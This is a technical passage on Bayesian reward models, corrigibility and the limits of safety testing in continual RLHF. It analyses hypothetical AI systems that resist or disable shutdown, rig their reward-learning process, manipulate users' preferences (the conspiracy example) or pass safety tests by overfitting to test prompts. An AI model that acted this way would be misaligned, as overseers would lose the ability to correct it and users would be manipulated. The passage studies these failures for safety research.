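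Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well the posterior predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. In one run with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary updating. They caution that it is unclear how often real data cause this failure.

A lower learning rate can correct false precision in a reward model, but it can't fix wrong assumptions about people's preferences. In the medical example with 100 annotators, η = 0.01 would widen the standard deviation from 0.02 to a more realistic 0.20. The estimate would still be a single difference of 0.41, which wouldn't show that the annotators fall into two groups.

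### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about rewards might also make a machine willing to accept correction, a property called corrigibility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, a kind of problem called an assistance game. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

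Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −30 if it is bad, and being off is worth 0. If the robot believes the action is 80% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting is worth 8, because a human who judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The table also shows what happens if the human is wrong 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
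|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 8.00 | 7.30 |
| 99% | 9.60 | 9.90 | 9.39 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

Waiting is never worse than acting if the human is perfect, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain. If the human can make mistakes, the robot does better by acting at once when it is more than about 98.3% sure that the action is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

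Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative, for a robot whose belief about the action's value U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. In a correction, the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's information, and it disappears as σ² goes to zero. The second is the loss from being overruled.

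A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making the robot more uncertain about human preferences than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer to the human, but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The argument applies to systems that use the posterior when they act, such as a guardrail that refers uncertain commands to a person. Ordinary RLHF does not produce such a system. Even if the reward model is Bayesian, the posterior is used only in training, and the finished policy does not use it to decide whether to ask for help.

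### When the true reward is missing

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error violates this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

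A robot with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down, since being off is worth 0. In 5% of games this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, more than the other games can add to it.

Carey considers several fixes. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order works unless the robot can avoid the situation in which the order takes effect. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down makes it almost indifferent to whether it shuts down, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button defeats the safeguard.

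Checking the robot's predictions does not always reveal the error either. In another of Carey's examples, a robot obeys the human for a trial period and acts alone only if it has predicted the orders accurately. But its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the human perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that it still works if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

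### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about human preferences would not make a capable machine corrigible, even if its shutdown mechanism had no faults. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games.

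Suppose a machine considers three reward functions equally likely. Each has a best plan that is worth 100 if that function is right and nothing otherwise, so guessing now is worth 33 on average. If people switched the machine off and carried on alone, they would achieve 50, so shutting down is better than guessing. But the machine could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then act. If the study reduces the value by 5, this option is worth 95.

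The machine has calculated correctly if the true reward is one of the three, but it makes the same calculation and resists shutdown just as firmly if the true reward is a fourth function under which all three plans are terrible. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a machine that is unsure only about people's favourite colour. It asks, learns that the answer is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

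Russell replies that the machine in this story is certain of something false, which can happen only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, it would stay cautious and keep asking permission. It would ask even before collecting more information, unless it was sure that people would not object. Russell adds that a small error need not matter, because a machine whose reward function was 0.1% off might still deliver 99.9% of the possible benefit, far more than people could achieve alone.

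Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Even a rule that led to the right values would not produce a machine that let people correct it, although they would never need to. The disagreement is over whether a machine could form a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would fix.

The results on misspecification show that this can happen with ordinary models. In the medical example, a second batch of 10,000 comparisons would reduce the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.014 without revealing the two groups. Russell's point about small errors also assumes that the learned reward delivers close to the same benefit as the true one, but Bayesian updating selects for rewards that predict choices accurately. The Pell Grant model, for example, predicts users' choices exactly and still recommends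 the worse policy.

Later work on assistance games tries to get more information out of human behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses actions that suit more than one goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the human takes an action that is the only best choice for the first goal but one of two equally good choices for the second. The robot's belief in the first goal then rises only to two-thirds, even if the human never makes mistakes. The paper's solution relies on a human who chooses actions partly to teach and a robot that interprets them accordingly. This can help the robot tell candidate goals apart, but it cannot add a goal that the prior left out.

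*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is closer to Carey's recommendation because it does not derive obedience from uncertainty about human preferences. It gives the agent a small set of separate objectives and proves that they are enough for corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game. One part of the design checks whether the switch works, meaning that the agent shuts down if it waits and the human chooses "off". A working switch is much easier to define than everything people value, but the agent still has to judge correctly whether the switch works.

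## What happens to the posterior when learning never stops?

An exact posterior can keep absorbing new comparisons without losing information, and if people's preferences stay fixed, it becomes more accurate over time. In continual RLHF, however, large models need approximations, whose errors build up from one update to the next. Preferences also change, so old comparisons can concentrate the posterior on preferences people no longer hold. The policy also affects its own training data, because it determines which responses people compare and may influence what they want.

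### Yesterday's posterior is today's prior

Bayes' rule can process comparisons one batch at a time. If θ stands for the reward model's weights and D₁ to Dₜ for the batches in order, then

p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ p(Dₜ | θ) · p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁)

The last factor is the posterior after the previous batch, which serves as the prior for the new one. In the earlier example, three candid choices out of four made hypothesis 1 about 2.67 times as probable as hypothesis 2. A second batch with the same result multiplies the odds by 2.67 again, to 7.1, which gives hypothesis 1 a posterior of 88%. Processing all eight choices together, or in any other order, gives the same answer, so the developer could delete each batch after using it. This works as long as θ captures everything that old batches reveal about new ones. The survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) calls Bayesian inference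 a natural match for continual learning for this reason.

*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating forgets nothing, as judged by a test that trains a learner on data generated from its own predictions. Such data contain no new information, so if the training changes the learner's predictions on average, the learner has lost information. After the first four choices in the example, the learner gives a 69% chance that the next one will be candid. A candid choice would raise that forecast to 74% and a flattering one would lower it to 59%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is again 69%. Exact Bayesian learners pass this test even if all their hypotheses are wrong. Ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent fail it, even on data whose distribution never changes.

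### Passing on an approximation

Nobody can store the exact posterior of a large network, so practical methods pass on an approximation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) derived elastic weight consolidation from such an approximation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

1. Train the network on task A and call the resulting weights θ*.
2. Approximate the posterior after task A by a Gaussian centred on θ*, as in the Laplace approximation, but ignore correlations between weights. Each weight i then needs only one number, Fᵢ, which measures how sharply task A constrains it.
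3. Use this Gaussian as the prior for task B, which means minimizing

loss on B + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The setting λ determines how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to task A. Suppose task B alone would move each of two weights by 1, and its loss has a curvature of 10 for each. With λ = 1, a weight with F = 100 moves by only 0.09, while a weight with F = 1 moves by 0.91.

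Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games in turn. It learned to play several games with the penalty, but never more than one at a time without it. The system also replayed recent experience and reserved a few weights for each game.

Ignoring correlations can distort what the network has learned. Suppose the data show that two weights add up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but don't show how the total divides between them. The approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so the total and the difference between the weights both have a standard deviation of 0.14. That is too high for the total and too low for the difference, which the data don't constrain. The next update will resist a change in the difference as strongly as a change in the total.

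*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that in 2018 Huszár questioned its use for more than two. After task B, the network's weights already reflect task A, so a developer who keeps the penalty for A when adding one for B pulls the weights towards A's solution twice.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, used variational inference instead. After each batch, their method chooses the distribution qₜ, usually a Gaussian, that maximizes

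E[log p(Dₜ | θ)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The previous approximation replaces the prior. This would be exact Bayesian inference if the true posterior always belonged to the chosen family, but it rarely does. Nguyen and colleagues recognized that errors might accumulate over repeated approximations, so they added a small store of old examples for the method to revisit.

The errors accumulate because each update starts from the last approximation rather than the true posterior. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) shows that the error from this substitution can be arbitrarily large. Even if each update preserved 99% of the information from earlier ones, only 37% would remain after 100 updates. At Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

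In *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) measured the decline over a sequence of ten tasks, each requiring the model to recognize handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. With variational continual learning, average accuracy on the tasks seen so far fell from 95% after two tasks to 78% after ten. Their own method finished at 89%. It keeps each new approximation close to several earlier ones, so that one bad approximation does less damage, and it also replays some old data. Ordinary training on each task in turn finished at 40%, far below even the basic variational method.

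### A test with a better posterior

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) found that variational continual learning with a single output layer barely beat ordinary training on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs to learn in turn. The crude Gaussian approximation was an obvious possible cause, so in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* they asked whether a better approximation would solve the problem.

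They replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the nearly exact sampling method that Izmailov and colleagues used. Because the method takes so much computation, they used a tiny network with ten hidden units on five simple tasks, each requiring it to separate two classes of points on a plane.

1. Sample network weights from the posterior for the first task.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples. Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture can have several peaks.
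3. Use the mixture as the prior for the next task, sample again, and repeat.

The network forgot the earlier tasks anyway. Over ten runs, the method did no better than the variational method with a single output layer, and clearly worse than a variational version with a separate output layer for each task. Kessler and colleagues concluded that the separate layers, not the posterior, preserved the old knowledge in that version. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results.

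They then looked for the cause. When the network trained on all five tasks at once, it classified every test point correctly, so a single network could handle them all. The sampler had converged, and weights drawn from the fitted mixture did as well on the current task as the original samples. The remaining weak point was the fitted mixture, which left out regions of the posterior that mattered for the next task. A more flexible density model was too unstable to use.

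This is consistent with Sanati and colleagues' theorem, because the mixture is still an approximation. But it shows how hard it is to pass on a posterior accurately, even for a tiny network. The mixture also passed a test on current data, so such tests can miss the problem.

Kessler and colleagues recommend modelling how the data are generated instead of carrying a posterior over weights from one task to the next. Their method gives each class of image an average position in the network's feature space and updates those positions with exact formulas. It reached 94% accuracy on a harder version of Split-MNIST, compared with 33% for variational continual learning and 53% when variational continual learning also stored old examples. But their method also stores 200 examples per task, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the exact formulas.

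More recent work has found the same weakness in other methods. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, studied networks that take in a dataset and output an approximate posterior directly. Updating these networks on successive datasets made them forget, but both replay and elastic weight consolidation reduced the forgetting. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that updating only the posterior over the last layer worked well at first but deteriorated in deeper networks, where the last layer contains a smaller share of the weights. Many Bayesian reward models also use a posterior over the last layer of a very deep network.

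A developer can avoid most of these errors by storing every comparison and refitting the reward model from scratch. This takes more computation each time, and privacy rules may force the developer to delete some users' data. Refitting also treats old and new comparisons as evidence about the same preferences.

### When preferences move

Kessler and colleagues also give an example of a learner that fails even though its inference is exact. The learner estimates a number from noisy observations and assumes the number never changes. The first 110 observations are scattered around −1 and the next 110 around +1.

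Suppose the true value changes from −1 to 1 halfway through 220 observations, the noise has a variance of 1, and the prior is very wide. After n observations, the estimate is their average, and its standard deviation is 1/√n. After all 220, the estimate is close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so both true values are about 15 standard deviations away. If the change comes after 20 observations instead, the estimate is about 0.82, which is 2.7 standard deviations from the current value and 27 from the old one.

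This learner has forgotten nothing by Sanati and colleagues' definition. It gives every observation equal weight, which is a mistake once the old ones are out of date.

The same can happen to a reward model if, as in the earlier example, an annotator chooses the candid answer over the flattering one 80% of the time in spring and 40% in autumn. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to 1,000 comparisons from each season estimates the candid answer's reward to be 0.41 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.05, although the annotator now prefers the flattering answer. With so little uncertainty, pessimism again makes almost no difference.

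A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity, allows for such changes. It assumes that the quantity takes a random step between observations, with variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate after the last observation and the noise variance is still 1, then

new P = (P + q) / (P + q + 1)

With q = 0, the posterior variance P shrinks towards zero as data arrive. With q = 0.01, it settles at 0.095, a standard deviation of about 0.31, however much data arrive. The filter also gives recent observations more weight than it does with q = 0, so it recovers from a change much faster.

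| Drift variance per step | Standard deviation in the long run | Weight of the newest observation | Observations needed to make up 95% of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | falls towards 0 | 2,090, if the change comes after 110 observations |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 10% | 30 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 62% | 3 to 4 |

The developer has to choose a drift rate. A low rate gives precise estimates that may be out of date, while a high rate gives current estimates that are mostly noise. The developer can use past prediction errors to estimate how fast preferences have been moving, but not how fast they will move next month. Even a filter with a reasonable drift rate can be badly overconfident after a sudden change. With q = 0.01, the typical modeled step is about 0.1. If the true value jumps from −1 to +1, the filter's estimate starts more than six standard deviations from the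 true value and takes about 30 observations to catch up.

Any guarantee based on such a posterior therefore depends on an assumed drift rate. The time-uniform bound on harm has the same limitation, because one of its theories must describe the drift correctly.

Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, dealt with the problem by limiting the network's memory. They showed that without any forgetting, the variance of each weight shrinks towards zero over time. The network then becomes overconfident and can no longer learn, which they call catastrophic remembering. Their method, MESU, approximates the posterior given only the last N batches. If H is the curvature that one batch contributes and σ₀² is the prior variance, a weight's variance settles at

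1 / (N·H + 1/σ₀²)

On a sequence of 200 digit-recognition tasks, MESU outperformed established methods at classifying images, learning new tasks and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The developer has to choose the memory length N, which plays the same role as the drift rate in a Kalman filter. The derivation also assumes that every batch in the window carries the same information, which Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice.

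A limited memory may be dangerous when the evidence concerns rare harms. If 1% of comparisons involve drug doses and the memory covers the last 1,000 comparisons, only about ten of those involve doses. What the reward model learned from thousands of earlier dose comparisons fades back towards the prior, although an overdose is just as dangerous as before. A developer might want preferences about tone to fade quickly and evidence about harm to last, but would then need separate drift rates and a reliable way to tell the two apart.

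### When the policy shapes its own evidence

The policy determines which responses people see, and so which parts of the reward model go out of date. Suppose the policy stops writing a certain kind of response when the variance of its reward is 0.095. With a drift variance of 0.01 per step, the variance rises to about 1.1 after 100 steps without a comparison. The pessimistic rule with β = 0.5 therefore lowers the response's score by another point, so the conflict between caution and exploration gets worse over time.

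The policy may also affect the answers that people give. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it learns. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

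Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer. In a small simulated version, an agent can collect money, worth 10 if "banker" is the right answer, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if "doctor" is right. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. If the agent asks neither parent, it treats the two answers as equally likely. For comparison, a second agent always pursues the career that the mother would recommend, which they treat as correct.

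| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what its mother will say, but walks over to ask because only her answer makes "banker" official. In the second, it knows either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. The process in the third row is not riggable because both parents are equally likely to say "banker". But the agent can still choose whose answer counts, and it chooses the closer parent instead of the right one.

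Riggable processes can also lead to wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother reduced the reward by 1 point whichever career was right, an agent in the simplest version of the example would still ask her, because it would get 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father is better under either reward function considered separately.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have reported if it had followed some default behaviour, such as never being switched on. The agent can still influence what people say, but not what they would have said under the default. However, it is difficult to find out what they would have said, and the developer has to define the process rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process that people can modify while it runs is almost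 certainly riggable. Continual RLHF is such a process, because developers keep revising the reward model.

Whether a policy learns to exploit this depends on how it is trained. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed during each round of policy training, so influencing later comparisons doesn't increase the policy's reward. The risk is greater when live users supply the rewards. If training also credits a response with the same user's later reactions, a response that makes the user easier to please will receive more reward.

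### Which preferences should count?

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy assumes that there is a correct reward function to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences really change, partly because of the AI system. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and rates them −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he rates them +100. A system that maximizes his ratings as they occur will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

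Using Bob's initial preferences would prevent this only if he did not believe in conspiracies when the developer learned those preferences. If he already did, the system would try to keep him believing in them, even if he later began to change his mind. Retraining the reward model might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

Initial preferences can also lead people to outcomes they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate.

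Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all have flaws. Standard RLHF for language models is most like judging everything by the person's final preferences, because annotators rate a response after reading it. For Bob, that objective favours manipulation even when the system plans only one step ahead. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing.

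These toy examples use invented rewards, and RLHF only loosely matches any one objective. The examples do not show how often deployed systems change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

A Bayesian reward model doesn't resolve the question, because a posterior can describe Bob's new preferences perfectly. It may not even show that the policy caused the change. Suppose the policy shifts users' preferences towards flattery by 0.01 between observations. A Kalman filter with a drift variance of 0.01 would lag by only about 0.1, a third of its standard deviation. After 100 observations, preferences would have moved by 1, and the filter's predictions would have been accurate throughout. To detect the influence, the developer would need a comparison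 group, such as similar people who had not used the model.

### Keeping safety training through later updates

Even if people's views on safety never changed, later training could undo what a policy has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a LessWrong post, argues that safety training currently benefits from coming last. If a model keeps learning after release, updates can change its goals, and pre-release tests become less informative about the model people use. According to the post, these risks are much more serious when updates are hard to interpret and can take the model arbitrarily far from the tested version.

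Developers can apply the methods above to both the reward model and the policy by replaying old comparisons or safety examples, anchoring important weights, or limiting how quickly old evidence fades. But most of the evidence for these methods comes from small image-classification tasks, which are only a rough guide to how well the methods preserve preferences or safe behaviour in a language model.

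In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on language models, but to protect general abilities from safety training rather than to protect safety from later training. The method computes the gradients of the loss on a few general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and removes any component along those gradients from each safety update. A very small step in the remaining direction leaves the general losses almost unchanged. In two-stage safety training, the average gain across safety and general benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

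A developer could reverse the roles and protect safety examples while training on new tasks. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and they describe their theory as a first-order argument, not a global guarantee. Small errors can add up over many steps. Suppose the protected loss is half the squared distance from some ideal point, and the model starts at a distance of 1. If every step is 0.01 long and exactly perpendicular to the gradient, each one raises the loss by only 0.00005, but after 10,000 steps the loss has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

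The theory behind these methods varies in strength, but none of it bounds the probability of harm.

| Method | What the theory shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian updating | Updates lose no information | Whether any hypothesis is true, and how to compute the posterior |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The penalty approximates Bayes' rule for two tasks | How much the network forgets |
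| Variational continual learning | Updates are exact if every posterior belongs to the chosen family | How large the errors are otherwise |
| Limited memory (MESU) | Uncertainty does not shrink to zero | How long the memory should be |
| Counterfactual reward learning | The agent cannot influence the reward function it learns | How to find out what people would have said |
| Gradient projection | A very small step barely changes the protected losses | What happens over many steps |

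A developer who needs a bound on harm after each update has to find it elsewhere, for instance by testing the updated policy directly.

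## Can repeated safety tests give the guarantee instead?

Tests can bound a policy's average measured harm without a posterior or a correct prior. The developer trains a policy by any method, runs it on prompts not used in training, and releases it only if the results are good enough. But every update needs a new test, later tests need more prompts than early ones, and no test of practical size can rule out very rare catastrophes.

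### High-confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses human comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a guarantee with a four-step method called HC-RLHF.

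1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate policy on the training set under an inflated constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit τ, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the test that follows.
3. Run the candidate on the m prompts in the safety set, score its responses with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

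U = average score + t · s / √m

4. If U is at most τ, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer can keep the old model.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample and a failure probability δ of 10%, t is about 1.28.

The method can return a policy that violates the limit only if the policy's true average cost is above τ while U is not. U is then below the true average cost it is supposed to bound, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate, so the bound holds even if a bad reward model produces a candidate that fails the test.

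Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the failure rate only on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ set to 10%, and found no failures in 30 trials. If the trials were independent, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, but these trials resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

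In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 4,000 safety prompts, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits tested, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 other prompts, a GPT-4 model judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

### What the bound covers

The theorem bounds the average output of a learned cost model on a fixed population of prompts, and that output can differ from actual harm. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), an expert reviewed 94 responses that Safe RLHF's cost model had marked as safe and found 8 of them unsafe. Training can make this worse by steering the policy towards responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Testing on new prompts does not expose the problem, because the same cost model scores the responses.

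The limit is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and used only Bradley-Terry comparisons, which give scores no natural zero, so a cost of zero doesn't mark the boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

An average can hide serious failures too. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes constraining the whole distribution of costs, which still come from a learned model, so that costs above any given level are no more common than under a reference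 policy.

The t-test also assumes that the sample average has a Gaussian distribution. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000 and all the others cost about −1. The true average is 9, above a limit of zero, but a sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing no costly response, in which case the language model passes the test. A cost model is unlikely to produce a score that high, but in practice rare responses can cause most of the harm.

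Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires a known range for the costs but no Gaussian assumption. In this example the range is so wide that bounding the average cost to within 1 would take about 12 billion prompts.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) aims for a guarantee about the true reward, which nobody observes. Its algorithm, POSTPI, takes a set of human preferences and an initial policy, and returns a policy. The probability that the returned policy is worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ. The paper supports the theory with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

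A guarantee about an unobserved reward needs an assumption about how preferences depend on that reward. In the earlier Pell Grant example, comparisons alone could not show which answer benefited users more on average. The guarantee is also relative to the initial policy, so it offers little protection if that policy is already harmful.

### Testing every update

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) developed an earlier version of this kind of test and repeated it as a policy improved, with a separate failure probability δ for each test. If a developer tests 100 unsafe policies independently and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one policy passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

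Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of any false pass over k rounds was at most 2δ. In a 2017 correction, Thomas changed this limit to the smaller of kδ and 1. For 100 rounds with δ at 5%, the original limit is 10%, but the corrected limit is 100%, which is no guarantee.

The remedy is to divide one error budget, δ, among all the tests. If test t is allowed a failure probability of δ/(t(t+1)), the shares are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ however many updates follow. Later tests have smaller shares, so they need more data.

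Suppose that people label each response as harmful or harmless. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true harm rate is at most 0.01 above the observed rate, except with probability δₜ, if the number of prompts is at least

n = ln(1/δₜ) / (2 × 0.01²)

The table uses a total budget of 5%. Its last column shows how many responses the developer must test to conclude that the harm rate is below 1%, if none of them is harmful.

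| Update | Share of the error budget | Prompts for a margin of 0.01 | Prompts if no response is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 18,400 | 370 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 38,500 | 770 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 61,100 | 1,220 |

At one minute per label, the hundredth test takes about 1,000 hours of work. If updates arrive every five hours, as Cursor's can, about 200 people would have to label responses continuously.

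The test in the last column needs far fewer responses because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any harm rate, including rates near 50%, where sampling error is largest. But a rule that accepts a policy only if its sample contains no harmful responses rejects many good policies. A policy with a harm rate of 0.1%, well below the 1% limit, has only a 30% chance of producing 1,220 harmless responses in a row.

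The developer also has to choose what to compare each update with. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) considers a rule that approves any update shown to be acceptably close to the current model. If each update may raise the harm rate by 0.1 percentage points, 100 approvals could raise it by 10 points even if every test result is correct. Comparing every update with the same limit on the harm rate prevents this gradual increase, but the developer still has to divide the error budget.

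### Why test prompts wear out

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent of the policy. Reusing the same prompts breaks this assumption, because a developer who has seen the results of one test uses them, directly or indirectly, to build the next candidate. In the extreme case, a policy could pass every test by learning to refuse all 4,000 test prompts, yet behave dangerously everywhere else.

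The dependence can arise even if nobody trains on the test prompts. In one version of the method by Thomas and colleagues, the first test's result determines which policy collects the next batch of data. That data then shapes the second candidate, whose test reuses the first test's data. They judged the resulting bias to be small in practice, and their measured error rates stayed below 0.6% when 5% was allowed, but their proof does not cover it.

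Test prompts can be reused to a limited extent if the analysis corrects for the reuse. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe reporting only coarse results to the developer and correcting for every modification those results could have led to. If the developer learns only whether each candidate passed, 100 tests can lead to at most about 2¹⁰⁰ different candidates. Dividing a 5% chance of error among all of them requires about 362,000 prompts for a margin of 0.01, compared with about 5.2 million if each of the 100 tests used fresh prompts. Feng and colleagues improve on this correction by using the similarity between successive models, which lets them approve more beneficial changes.

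Reusing test data saves labels for medical algorithms because a patient's correct diagnosis stays the same whichever model makes the prediction. A language model may write a new response to every prompt after each update, and each new response needs a label. Testing 100 policies on the same 362,000 prompts could therefore take 36 million labels, seven times as many as testing them on fresh prompts. Reuse helps mainly when prompts are scarce or a cost model scores the responses.

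### Confidence sequences

A similar problem arises within a single test. An ordinary 95% bound is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. If the developer checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as the policy passes, an unsafe policy has many chances to pass, and the error rate rises above the stated 5%. Usama and Qadir (2026) avoid this problem in *Where Did the Update Go?* by using a confidence sequence.

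A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 1 − δ. Because this bound is time-uniform, meaning it holds at every sample size at once, the developer can stop testing whenever the evidence is strong enough. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops versions that work without a maximum sample size.

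*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simple construction that divides the total failure probability δ among sample sizes. The interval after n observations is assigned 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the interval's width. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, the interval extends 3.4 percentage points either side of the observed rate, compared with 1.4 points for an interval whose sample size is fixed in advance. More refined constructions give narrower intervals.

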